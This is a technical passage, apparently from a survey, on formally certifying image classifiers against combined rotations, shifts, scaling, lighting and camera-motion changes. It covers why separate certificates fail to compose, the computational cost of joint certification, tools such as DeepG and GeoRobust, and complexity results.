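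To see what can go wrong there, rescale the two parameters to a and b, each between −1 and 1, and suppose the margin of the true class is

g(a, b) = 1.5 − |a| − |b|.

When b = 0, the margin is at least 0.5 for every a, so the rotation certificate is correct. The scaling certificate is correct for the same reason. But at the corners the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the network gives the wrong label. The network fails wherever |a| + |b| exceeds 1.5, a region that covers an eighth of the rectangle. A more precise certifier could not certify the whole rectangle, because the joint claim is false.

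With three transformations, certifying each pair jointly does not guarantee that the network is robust to all three together. If the margin is 2.5 − |a| − |b| − |c|, it is at least 0.5 whenever one of the parameters is zero, so all three pairs pass. But at the corners of the box, where |a| = |b| = |c| = 1, the margin is again −0.5.

### Why the certificates do not chain

Another idea is to apply the certificates one after the other. Write R_θ(x) for the image rotated by θ and S_λ(x) for the image scaled by λ. The two certificates prove that

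f(R_θ(x)) = t for every θ, and f(S_λ(x)) = t for every λ,

where t is the true class. The joint claim is that

f(S_λ(R_θ(x))) = t for every θ and every λ.

The scaling certificate covers only scaled copies of the original image x. After a rotation, the software scales a different image, R_θ(x), which may be closer to the point where the network fails. In the example, a full rotation (a = 1) leaves a margin of 0.5, and any scaling with |b| above 0.5 makes the margin negative.

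The chain therefore needs a scaling certificate for every rotated image. Certifying scaling at twenty angles covers twenty parallel lines in the rectangle but leaves the gaps between them uncertified. To close the gaps, the certifier has to prove the scaling property for a whole range of rotated images at once, which is the same joint problem.

### Facts that would let separate results combine

**A limit on the rate of change.** Suppose a certifier has proved that the margin changes by at most L per unit of a, everywhere in the box. If the scaling certificate also supplies a lower bound c on the margin along its own line, then

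g(a, b) ≥ c − L|a|

for every a and b. In the example, L = 1 and c = 0.5, so this proves the strip where |a| is below 0.5. The same argument from the rotation line proves the strip where |b| is below 0.5, and the two strips cover three quarters of the rectangle. Starting from the margin of 1.5 at the centre and using both rates proves the property wherever |a| + |b| is below 1.5, which is exactly where the network is right.

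The limit on the rates of change has to hold throughout the box. For example, the margin g(a, b) = 1 − 2a²b² is 1 everywhere on the lines a = 0 and b = 0, and both of its rates of change are zero there. At the corners the margin is −1, which even exact measurements along the lines would not reveal.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the pixel values of a transformed image change at a limited rate as each transformation parameter varies. If the network's output also changes at a limited rate as the pixels vary, then so does the margin as the parameters vary. A useful limit for the network is hard to find because computing its smallest Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. The paper's tool, GeoRobust, instead uses the steepest slope it has measured, so its lower bound on the margin, like H²V's result, depends on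 an estimate that may be too low.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) bounds the rate for a smoothed classifier, which averages a network's predictions over random transformations. The method adds up the bound along a curve that starts at the untransformed image, and one successful check covers every point on the curve. The curve can run diagonally across the box, so it can reach combinations that the separate lines miss.

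If the margin falls throughout the box as b grows, it is lowest at b = 1, so one rotation certificate at the largest scaling factor covers the whole box. The usual rotation certificate, at a scaling factor of 1, would not be enough because it does not lie along that edge of the box. The condition fails for any margin that peaks at the untransformed image, as in the first example.

If the margin were concave in the parameters, it would be positive everywhere on the line segment between any two points where it is positive, because the graph of a concave function never dips below the straight line between two of its points. The two certified lines end at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), so the two certificates would then cover the diamond with these four corners, which is half the area of the rectangle. With d parameters, the diamond fills only 1/d! of the box, which is a sixth for three parameters and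 a twenty-fourth for four. The margin in the first example is concave, but it is still not positive at some points of the rectangle outside the diamond.

A network's margins need not be concave, and experiments suggest they are not. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss, a measure of error that rises as the margins fall, against rotation and shift for individual images. If all the margins were concave, the loss would be convex and could have isolated peaks only at the corners of the box, but the plots contain many local peaks. Attacks that follow the gradient can also get stuck at these peaks. On CIFAR-10, such an attack left a standard network with 63% accuracy, while a grid search over the same range reduced it to 3%.

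**Effects that add up.** If each transformation lowered the margin by an amount that did not depend on the other, the joint margin would be

g(a, b) = g(a, 0) + g(0, b) − g(0, 0).

This gives the correct value of −0.5 at the corners of the first example, but for 1 − 2a²b² it gives 1 instead of −1. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a testing tool that relies on a related assumption to predict a network's robustness to three or more simultaneous changes from tests of one or two. According to the paper, the predictions can be wrong when a model reacts to larger combinations in ways the smaller tests do not reveal, and a modest number of tests with three changes improves them. This approach is reasonable for deciding what to test next, but a certificate would need a proof that no such reactions exist.

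### Order and repeated interpolation

Before a certifier can prove anything about a combination, the user has to define it precisely, because the same parameters can produce different images.

The order matters for many pairs of transformations. For example, rotating by θ and then shearing by a factor s gives a different result from shearing first. For a pixel at distance r from the centre, the preimages under the two orders are s · sin θ · r pixels apart. With a rotation of 10° and a shear of 0.1, this is 0.24 pixels at the middle of an edge in a 28×28 image and 1.9 pixels in a 224×224 image. Rotation and uniform scaling about the centre commute, so their order does not change the preimage.

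The result of changing brightness and contrast can also depend on the order of the changes. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, clip pixel values to the range 0 to 1 after each change. Adding 0.2 to a pixel of value 0.9 therefore gives 1, and multiplying by 0.7 then gives 0.7. In the opposite order, the result is 0.83.

Like nearest-pixel rounding, interpolation makes the result depend on whether the software combines the steps first or produces a complete image after each one, even when the order of the steps does not matter. Take a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and shift it by half a pixel twice. Combining the shifts moves the white pixel by one place and leaves its value at 1. Interpolating after each shift spreads it over three pixels with the values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

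For the same reason, rotating an image twice by 5° gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 10°. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats rotation and scaling separately from transformations such as Gaussian blur, where applying them twice is the same as applying them once with a different parameter.

Applying transformations one at a time can also lose part of the image. If the software enlarges an image by 10%, crops it to its original size and then shrinks it back, padding replaces the original border. Combining the enlargement and the shrinking into one transformation would return the original image.

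A joint certificate from DeepG, the certifier of Balunović and colleagues, covers images interpolated once, so it does not extend to a system that saves an image after each transformation. How the image is produced can matter even for a single shift. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests shifts made by moving a cropping window separately from sub-pixel shifts made by bilinear interpolation.

The formula can also change the range. In Wang and colleagues' matrix for rotation with scaling, the scaling factor multiplies the cosines but not the sines. With a nominal angle of 20° and a factor of 0.9, that matrix rotates by 22° and scales by 0.91. A certificate for this formula would cover a slightly different set of images from one for ordinary rotation and scaling.

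### What combined attacks find

Attacks on real networks show that failures are common away from the separate lines. Engstrom and colleagues searched over rotations and shifts both separately and together, and the table gives the remaining accuracy in each case. The rows marked "robust training" are for networks trained on the worst of ten random combinations for each image.

| Network | Unchanged images | Rotation only | Shift only | Both |
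|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 71.0% | 89.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, robust training | 99.5% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 24.7% | 66.2% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, robust training | 91.3% | 81.8% | 83.0% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 45.0% | 60.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, robust training | 76.1% | 61.1% | 61.2% | 52.8% |

For the standard MNIST network, rotation alone lowers accuracy by 28 percentage points, shifting alone by 10, and the combined search by 73. Even if the rotation and shift failures affect entirely different images, they account for only 38 of those 73 points. At least 35% of the test images therefore withstand every rotation and every shift in the search but fail under some combination of the two. A sound certifier could issue joint certificates for at most 26% of the images, though separate certificates could in principle cover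 71% for rotation and 90% for shifts.

Hsiung and colleagues combined rotations of up to 10° with changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. Their attack applies the changes one after another and tunes each by following the gradient. On a standard ImageNet network with 76.1% accuracy, changing the hue reduced accuracy to 50.9%. Adding the other changes in turn lowered it to 45.8% with saturation, 33.4% with rotation, 25.8% with brightness and 21.1% with contrast. Rotation alone reduced accuracy by 7.9 points, but adding it to the changes in hue and saturation reduced accuracy by a further 12.4 points.

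The reasoning for MNIST also applies to their CIFAR-10 results. The five attacks lowered a standard network's accuracy by 26 points in total when applied separately, and the combined attack lowered it by 51. So the network classified at least about a quarter of the test images correctly under each separate attack but misclassified them under the combined one.

The order of the changes also mattered in these experiments. With the five changes in random order, the CIFAR-10 network kept 59.7% accuracy, but when the attack searched for a harmful order, accuracy fell to 44.2%. On an ImageNet network trained against small pixel changes, a contrast change followed by pixel noise fooled the network on 58.2% of the images it had classified correctly. Applying the noise first reduced this to 48.8%. Part of the difference may come from the attack, which tunes each change to the image left by the previous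 one.

Larger networks have the same problem. Wang and colleagues tested an ImageNet network with 74% accuracy against rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling by up to 10%. GeoRobust gave accuracies of 58% for rotation, 57% for shifts and 57% for shifts with scaling, but 46% for all three together. A grid search over all three also gave 46%. In a second experiment with eighteen classifiers, the accuracy of the most robust one, a large vision transformer, fell from 85.6% to 65.6% when all three transformations were combined.

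*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) extends the comparison beyond geometric changes to adversarial patches, small printed patterns designed to fool a classifier. Patches alone fooled a ResNet-18 in 46% of cases, and patches on noisy images fooled it in 77% to 78%.

Some of these drops occur because several changes alter an image more than one does. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) account for this by also measuring how closely each altered image resembles the original. They applied noise, blur, brightness and pixelation to 10,000 TinyImageNet images, at six levels each, including zero, and tested all 1,296 combinations. Testing each change separately would have covered only 21 of these, including the unchanged images. They then kept each combination unless another did more damage while leaving the image at least as close to the original. The remaining combinations involved from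 one to four changes, so the most damaging realistic failures were not limited to single changes.

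## What joint certification of several transformations costs

A joint certificate has to cover the whole parameter box, including the corners that separate certificates miss. The tools for single transformations can do this in principle, because they accept any number of parameters. But each added parameter multiplies the number of pieces the box must be split into and loosens the bounds on each piece.

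### The number of splits

If a certifier cuts each parameter's range into k pieces, d parameters give k^d splits, and each split needs its own proof. On MNIST, Super-DeepG, the GPU certifier of Cohen and colleagues, took 0.40 seconds to check 60 splits of a rotation range, or about 0.0067 seconds per split. The table shows the time per image with 20 pieces per parameter if every split took that long.

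| Parameters d | Splits | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.13 seconds |
| 2 | 400 | 2.7 seconds |
| 3 | 8,000 | 53 seconds |
| 4 | 160,000 | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 5.9 hours |
| 6 | 64 million | 4.9 days |

Higher resolution makes this worse. For images with sharp edges, the work for one geometric parameter grows as the cube of the image side m. Each further geometric parameter adds another factor of m, so the work for d parameters grows as m^(d+2). For rotation, scaling and shifts in two directions, with the shifts stated as a percentage of the width, that is m⁶. Going from 28 to 224 pixels would then increase the 18 minutes by a factor of 8⁶, or about 262,000, to nearly nine years.

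The time per split also changes with the number of parameters. Cohen and colleagues tested at most two parameters at once, for shifts of up to one pixel in each direction on MNIST. They cut each range into ten pieces, which gives 100 splits. DeepG certified 98% of the images in 460.93 seconds each, and Super-DeepG certified the same share in 1.34 seconds each. Super-DeepG therefore took about 0.013 seconds per split, twice as long as for rotation. If every further parameter doubled the time per split again, the four-parameter proof would take 2.4 hours instead of 18 minutes. This estimate is rough because Cohen and colleagues list the precision settings for their other comparisons with DeepG but not for this one. Their appendix gives formulas for any number of parameters, but all their experiments cover single transformations.

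Each split takes more computation when there are more parameters because Super-DeepG places a plane by trying every group of d + 1 samples, where d is the number of parameters. With ten samples there are 45 groups for one parameter and 252 for four, both of which are manageable. With 1,000 samples there are about 500,000 groups for one parameter and 8 trillion for four, so the method depends on ten samples being enough. Ten are enough for rotation, but a four-parameter box has 16 corners, more than the number of samples, so the planes may fit worse there and need a larger shift.

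The mesh that determines this shift is a bigger problem. For rotation, Super-DeepG checks the plane at about 250 points per split. A mesh with 250 points per parameter has 62,500 points for two parameters and 3.9 billion for four. With four parameters, computing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image at every point means computing 3 trillion pixel values per split. At a trillion pixel values per second, a GPU would need nearly six days for the 160,000 splits.

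Even this mesh would be less precise than the one for rotation, because every parameter adds to the possible change between mesh points. If the gap between plane and pixel changes by at most Lᵢ per unit of parameter i, and the split has width hᵢ in that parameter, Super-DeepG has to allow for a change of

(L₁h₁ + L₂h₂ + … + L_d h_d) / (2N),

where N is the number of mesh points per parameter. With four equal terms, N has to be four times as large to keep the same tolerance, which raises the mesh to 1,000⁴, or a trillion points.

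With four parameters, a certifier that accepts a tolerance ten times as large needs 10,000 times fewer mesh points. DeepG avoids the uniform mesh by searching step by step. With one parameter, such a search can cut a box at its midpoint, but with several it also has to choose which parameter to cut. Balunović and colleagues multiply each side of the box by a bound on the rate of change in that direction and cut the side with the largest product, so the search does little work on parameters that hardly affect the pixel.

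Verifiers that take longer per split reach their limit much earlier. For rotation by up to 2° combined with shearing by up to 2% on CIFAR-10, Batten and colleagues cut each range in half, which gives four splits. With two planes per bound, verifying an image took 204.9 seconds, or about 51 seconds per split. At that rate, cutting each range into 20 would give 400 splits and take 5.7 hours for just these two parameters, although narrower splits might be quicker to solve. Using extra planes instead of splits may not avoid this growth, because fitting a separate plane to each half of every parameter's range takes 2^d planes for d parameters, or 16 for four.

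### How a plane gets looser

The bounds on each split also become looser as parameters are added. Take a split with centre c, and let δᵢ be the distance of parameter i from the centre and rᵢ the largest such distance. Where a pixel's value p is a smooth function of the parameters, Taylor's formula gives

p(c + δ) = p(c) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + smaller terms.

Here gᵢ is the slope of p with respect to parameter i, and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to parameters i and j. A plane can match the constant and the slopes exactly. Apart from the smaller terms, the error that remains is at most

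½ Σᵢ Σⱼ |Hᵢⱼ| rᵢrⱼ.

This double sum has d² terms. The d terms with i = j describe how the pixel's value curves as one parameter changes alone. The other d² − d mixed terms describe how the effect of one parameter depends on another. Certifying a single transformation with one parameter involves no mixed terms, because everything else is held fixed.

If every second derivative is at most M and every rᵢ equals r, the error is at most ½Md²r², which is sixteen times as large for four parameters as for one. To offset this, the certifier has to make the splits a quarter as wide in every parameter. With 80 pieces per parameter instead of 20, four parameters give 41 million splits, which would take Super-DeepG just over three days even at 0.0067 seconds each. Without the mixed terms, 40 pieces per parameter would be enough, and the proof would take under five hours.

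This is a worst case, since terms can cancel and some parameters do not interact. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, so a plane matches it exactly and splitting the brightness range does not tighten the pixel bounds. A contrast change multiplies the pixel's value, which a plane can also match exactly if nothing else changes. Combining contrast with rotation, however, produces a mixed term, because the same rotation changes the pixel by more at higher contrast.

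Rotation and scaling also interact. For a pixel 14 pixels above the centre of the image, a 10° rotation moves the preimage sideways by 2.43 pixels. Scaling alone does not move it sideways, because the pixel lies on the vertical axis. When the same rotation is combined with scaling, the sideways movement is 2.70 pixels at a factor of 0.9 and 2.21 at a factor of 1.1. A linear function that adds the two separate effects gives 2.43 in both cases.

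Interpolation produces mixed terms even for shifts, which move every preimage by exactly the amount of the shift. Take a white pixel with the value 1, surrounded by black pixels with the value 0. If the preimage moves a fraction a of a pixel across and a fraction b up, the interpolated value is

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab.

If only a or only b changes, the pixel value changes linearly, so a linear bound is exact. If both change, the value also depends on the product ab, which a linear bound can't match exactly. When a and b each range from 0 to 0.5, the best lower and upper planes are 0.125 apart on average, an eighth of the range from black to white. Halving both ranges reduces this gap to 0.031 but replaces each split with four smaller ones.

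The Taylor formula does not hold at the kinks between grid cells, and each extra parameter makes a split more likely to contain a kink because it adds movement. In a 28-pixel image, a 1° split moves the preimage of a corner pixel by only 0.35 pixels. If three more parameters each moved it equally far in the same direction, it would travel 1.4 pixels within one split and almost certainly cross a grid line.

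These crossings also slow the search that makes the planes sound. Batten and colleagues compute the range of slopes in each grid cell the preimage can reach and use the steepest slope from any cell. The resulting Lipschitz constant can be larger when the preimage can reach more cells.

### Bounding the chain one step at a time

A certifier can lose still more precision if it bounds each transformation separately. Suppose the software shifts an image by up to half a pixel in each direction, rotates it by exactly 45°, and then rotates it back. After the shift, a preimage can lie anywhere in a square with sides of 1 pixel, and after both rotations it lies in the same square. An interval program encloses the rotated square in an upright box with sides of 1.41 pixels. It then rotates this box and encloses it in another with sides of 2 pixels, which has four times the area of the true square. The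 two rotations add no uncertainty, so all the extra area comes from enclosing the result after each step.

Linear bounds avoid this loss because turning by a fixed angle is a linear operation. But they lose precision whenever two uncertain quantities are multiplied, such as a varying shift and the cosine of a varying angle, and a longer chain of transformations contains more of these products.

DeepG encloses only the final pixel value, so it avoids this accumulation however many transformations are composed. The mixed terms remain because they are part of the pixel's true value, not an artifact of how a program computes it.

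A longer chain of transformations still makes DeepG slower, because the intervals used to compute its Lipschitz constants widen along the chain and the search has to examine more boxes. In Super-DeepG, if the mesh stays the same size, a looser constant instead increases the shift and so loosens the final planes.

### DeepG's results on combined transformations

Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG and interval bounds on several combinations of transformations. They also used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of clothing. Ranges in the table run in both directions, and percentages are shares of the correctly classified images. The "attacked" column gives the share for which the network misclassified at least one of 100 randomly transformed versions.

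| Dataset | Transformations | d | Attacked | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 1 | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Shifts of 2 pixels | 2 | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| MNIST | Shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 5 | 0% | 1.0% | 72.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling 20% | 1 | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
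| Fashion-MNIST | Rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 3 | 3.6% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shearing 2% | 3 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 1 | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 2 | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 4 | 3.8% | 0% | 54.4% |

When more than one parameter varies, interval bounds certify at most 3.5% of the images, while DeepG certifies between 34% and 77%. Within each row, the two methods take about the same computing time, so the comparison is fair.

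The rows are much harder to compare with one another. Balunović and colleagues trained a separate network for each row, on images transformed as in the test. They also chose narrower ranges for the larger combinations. On MNIST, the certified share rises from 34% with four parameters to 72% with five, but the five-parameter test uses ranges 2.5 times narrower for rotation, scaling and contrast, and ten times narrower for brightness. Together, these four ranges cover a volume about 156 times smaller.

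The share of images left undecided, meaning neither certified by DeepG nor attacked successfully, allows a slightly better comparison because it excludes images for which the attack found a real failure. This share was between 1% and 18% for transformations with one parameter, 22% for shifts, and between 25% and 66% for the other combinations. Some of these images may have failures that 100 random tries missed, so the figures are upper limits on what a better proof could gain.

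DeepG left 42% of the images in the last row undecided, even though the ranges there are very small. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 1° and scaling it by 1% moves the preimage of a corner pixel by less than half a pixel, and a brightness change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 256-level scale.

### Camera motion

A moving camera can change six things at once. It can turn about three axes (roll, pitch and yaw) and move forwards, sideways or vertically. Durand and colleagues derived a formula for the resulting image when the scene is flat, such as a road surface or a traffic sign. The formula is a homography, which maps one view of a plane to another. For an output pixel (u, v), the preimage has the form

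(h₁/h₃, h₂/h₃),

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are linear functions of u and v, with coefficients that depend on the camera's motion. Dividing by h₃ produces perspective, so that distant parts of the plane look smaller. Some motions do not need this division. Roll, for example, is an ordinary rotation of the image, and a sideways movement produces a shear if the camera starts level and faces straight ahead.

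The general formula covers all six changes together, but Durand and colleagues varied only one at a time in their experiments. The table gives the share of images they certified for one network per dataset. Turns ranged from 0° to 5° and movements from 0 to 1 metre.

| Change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |
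| Forwards | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The method could not certify 95% of the MNIST images against pitch angles from 0° to 5° alone. The joint box for all six changes contains all of those angles, so the same method is unlikely to certify more images against the six changes together over these ranges.

Narrower ranges are easier to certify. On MNIST, the share of images certified against yaw was 76% for turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and 0% for up to 10°. Splitting the ranges would therefore help, but cutting each of six ranges into five pieces gives 15,625 combinations to certify.

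Their program is faster than the two-plane code of Batten and colleagues that it builds on. For plain rotations of up to 5°, it reduced the time for computing the pixel bounds from 87.6 to 7.0 seconds on MNIST and from 910.3 to 98.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. It processes pixels in parallel and needs fewer search steps because it halves the parameter range from the first step. For rotations of up to 20°, the time on CIFAR-10 fell less, from 891 to 531 seconds. The area between the bounds shrank by about 1% for the small rotations and by up to 7% for the large ones. At 98.7 seconds per split, computing the bounds for 15,625 splits of one CIFAR-10 image would still take about 18 days, not including verification.

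Certifying several pose changes together would also need more mathematics. The search needs an upper bound on how fast each preimage moves. For each pose change, Durand and colleagues worked out where in the range the movement can be fastest, assuming the other five stay fixed. When all six vary, the point where movement is fastest depends on all of them.

If one of these limits is too low, the whole certificate can be unsound. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected the code they had built on. The code had left the plane's slope out of the Lipschitz constant, even though the slope affects the gap between the plane and the pixel's value.

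### Several objects that move separately

So far, every transformation has applied to the whole image. In many scenes, objects move independently, and the image depends on the parameters of all of them. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) certifies neural networks that control a machine directly from such images. The method computes a set guaranteed to contain every position and speed the machine can reach from a given range of starting states.

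One of their test cases is Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms. The first arm rotates about a fixed point, so its image has one parameter, the angle θ₁. The second arm hangs from the end of the first. Its image rotates by its own angle θ₂ and also shifts with the joint, so it has three parameters:

(r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁, θ₂),

where r is the length of the first arm in pixels.

The method gives each object a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers a pixel and 0 where it does not. DeepG computes linear bounds for each object's colours and mask, using only that object's parameters. With two objects in front of a background, the final pixel is

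Y = α₂Y₂ + (1 − α₂)(α₁Y₁ + (1 − α₁)Y₀),

where Y₀ is the background and Y₁ and Y₂ are the two objects. CROWN then bounds these products. Further steps carry the result through the controller and through the equations that describe how the machine moves.

Treating the objects separately keeps the number of parameters low in the hardest part of the calculation. If DeepG cut every parameter into 20 pieces, the two arms would need 20 + 8,000 enclosures separately, but 160,000 with all four parameters together. Separate treatment does not make the controller easier to verify, because the controller receives both arms in one image and its proof has to cover all their combinations.

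The separation also makes the bounds less precise. The two shifts of the second arm both depend on θ₁, but a parameter box lets them vary independently. If θ₁ ranges from 45° to 50°, the joint moves along a short arc, and the smallest box around that arc includes a position 4% further from the fixed point than the first arm can reach. Blending also loses some precision because CROWN bounds the products in the formula one at a time, though Estornell and colleagues compared the images before and after blending and found little extra looseness. They did not use CROWN for the rotations and shifts themselves because it can take too much memory and give bounds too loose to be useful.

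The table gives the time needed to bound one set of images. Pendulum has a single swinging arm, and CartPole has a pole balanced on a moving cart.

| System | 10×10 pixels | 25×25 | 50×50 | 100×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.12 s | 0.36 s | 1.13 s | 4.32 s |
| CartPole | 2.48 s | 4.83 s | 5.96 s | 17.28 s |
| Acrobot | 2.34 s | 4.92 s | 6.03 s | 26.20 s |

On 100-by-100-pixel colour images, the method produced useful bounds for several time steps. Estornell and colleagues report that earlier methods could not do this for even one step of CartPole or Acrobot. The bounds loosen over time because the method encloses the possible states after each step and starts the next step from that enclosure, as the interval program did when it turned a square twice. The bounds also tended to be looser at higher resolution, most clearly for Acrobot. The cause is uncertain because each resolution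 had its own controller, and the one for large images may behave less predictably.

The method needs a known model of the machine and a scene that divides cleanly into objects. A simulator provides both, but Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes would need further guarantees.

### Searching the parameters without an enclosure

Another method skips the enclosure and searches the joint box for the combination of parameters with the lowest margin. Wang and colleagues' tool, GeoRobust, runs the network at the centre of the box and then repeatedly cuts promising boxes into thirds. It computes no pixel bounds, so it avoids the looseness that mixed terms cause in them. It can also test large networks, and for a ResNet50 on ImageNet it found the worst combination in a few seconds on average.

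In the worst case, the number of times GeoRobust runs the network still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If it cuts each of d parameters up to D times, it can need 3^(dD) runs, as many as a full grid search. With three cuts per parameter, that is 27 runs for one parameter and 531,441 for four. The search is fast when it can skip most of the parameter box, but its lower bound on the margin is then only an estimate.

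H²V, the method of Zhang and colleagues, turns the joint problem into a search over a single parameter. It uses a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through every part of the parameter box, so each position along the curve stands for a combination of all the parameters. This makes the search simpler to organise, but the curve has to be extremely long to fill the box. Halving the distance between neighbouring test points in a box with d parameters takes 2^d times as many points, or sixteen times as many for four parameters.

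## Worst-case complexity when only a few parameters vary

For every certifier described so far, the computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, at least in the worst case. A better algorithm might avoid this growth, or the growth might be inherent in the problem. Complexity theory gives a partial answer, which depends on whether every pixel can vary independently or a few parameters determine the whole image.

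### When every pixel may vary

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it (one whose running time is at most a fixed power of the input's size) would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property, which is the question a complete verifier must answer. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output whose inputs are restricted to a tiny ball.

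A construction by Soltanalian shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of making a list of variables true or false so that every clause holds. A clause joins three terms, as in "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes four ReLUs. If the three terms have the values a, b and c, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause adds

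⅔ · [ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓)

to the output. This is 0 if all three terms are false and ⅓ if one, two or three are true. Soltanalian proved that inputs between 0 and 1 never beat the best choice of zeros and ones. For a formula with 300 clauses, the output therefore reaches 100 only if some choice satisfies every clause. A verifier that can decide whether the output always stays below 100 has solved the formula.

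To test whether such a network is hard to verify only because of its exact weights, Soltanalian added random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. The proof uses formulas in which either all clauses can hold together or at most nine tenths can. The gap between the two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses and exceeds the likely effect of the noise. With at least 64 clauses, the noise has a less than 0.04% chance of changing the correct answer. A complete verifier that was fast on average over the noise would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT, which most theorists consider impossible. The theorem covers networks chosen to be as hard as possible before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

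These constructions need a separate input for every variable in the formula. A transformation with one or two parameters can't set hundreds of pixels independently, so the proofs do not apply to it directly.

### Counting the linear pieces

A change of contrast α and brightness β is linear in both parameters, so it can serve as an extra layer in front of the network. The combined ReLU network has two inputs, α and β, instead of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. ReLUs can also express the clipping of pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, because clipping z gives ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

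In a network whose inputs are d parameters, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a point for one parameter and a line for two. With n neurons per layer, the first layer can cut a one-parameter range into at most n + 1 pieces and a d-parameter box into on the order of n^d pieces. The first layer is linear inside each piece, so the second layer can cut each piece again in the same way. With ℓ layers, including an output layer without ReLUs, the total can be on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d).

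The margin is linear on each piece, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of some piece. Evaluating the margin at every corner therefore gives the exact minimum. The table shows the largest possible number of pieces for n = 10,000. The last column omits constant factors.

| Parameters d | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 10²⁴ |
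| 4 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 10³² |

For four parameters and one hidden layer, n^d alone would give 10¹⁶, but the exact count is 24 times smaller.

In a shallow network, having few varying parameters greatly reduces the number of cases to check. A hundred unstable neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on/off combinations, and branch and bound may have to consider many of them. If all the neurons are in the first hidden layer and only one parameter varies, at most 101 of these combinations can occur. Splitting the parameter box first does not reduce this number, because every combination that can occur still occurs in at least one of the splits.

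Soltanalian used such a list to find the exact maximum of small noisy networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs. The 32 switching planes and the six faces of the input box give 38 planes, and a corner is a point where three of them meet. There are 8,436 ways to choose three planes out of 38, but with 10,000 ReLUs there would be about 170 billion ways to choose three.

### Exact methods for one and two parameters

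In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur published exact methods for restricting a network to a line or a plane. The line method processes the network one layer at a time and keeps a sorted list of parameter values, chosen so that every neuron processed so far is linear between neighbouring values. If the input to a neuron in the next layer is −0.2 at one listed value and 0.6 at the following one, it crosses zero a quarter of the way between them, and the method adds that point to the list. For a plane, the pieces are polygons, which the method cuts along straight lines. The running time depends on how many pieces occur, which can be far below the maximum.

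Suppose the brightness β increases by up to 0.1 and the margin is

0.03 − ReLU(β − 0.02) + 2 · ReLU(β − 0.06).

The list is then 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, with margins 0.03, 0.03, −0.01 and 0.03, so the network fails at β = 0.06. Because the margin is linear between neighbouring values, the method can also compute the full interval of failure, which runs from 0.05 to 0.07. The method uses no enclosure, so this is a real counterexample. Apart from rounding errors, the method is sound and complete.

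This method handles some spatial transformations exactly. A horizontal shift moves each preimage along a row of pixels, so bilinear interpolation averages only two neighbours, and the result is linear in the shift until the preimage reaches the next pixel. Horizontal shearing also keeps each preimage in its own row. For a 28-pixel image and shearing factors from −0.1 to 0.1, the pixel values change slope at only nine factors, which are zero and the eight at which an outer row has moved by exactly one pixel. The sheared images therefore form a path of ten straight segments, which the line method can follow without approximation.

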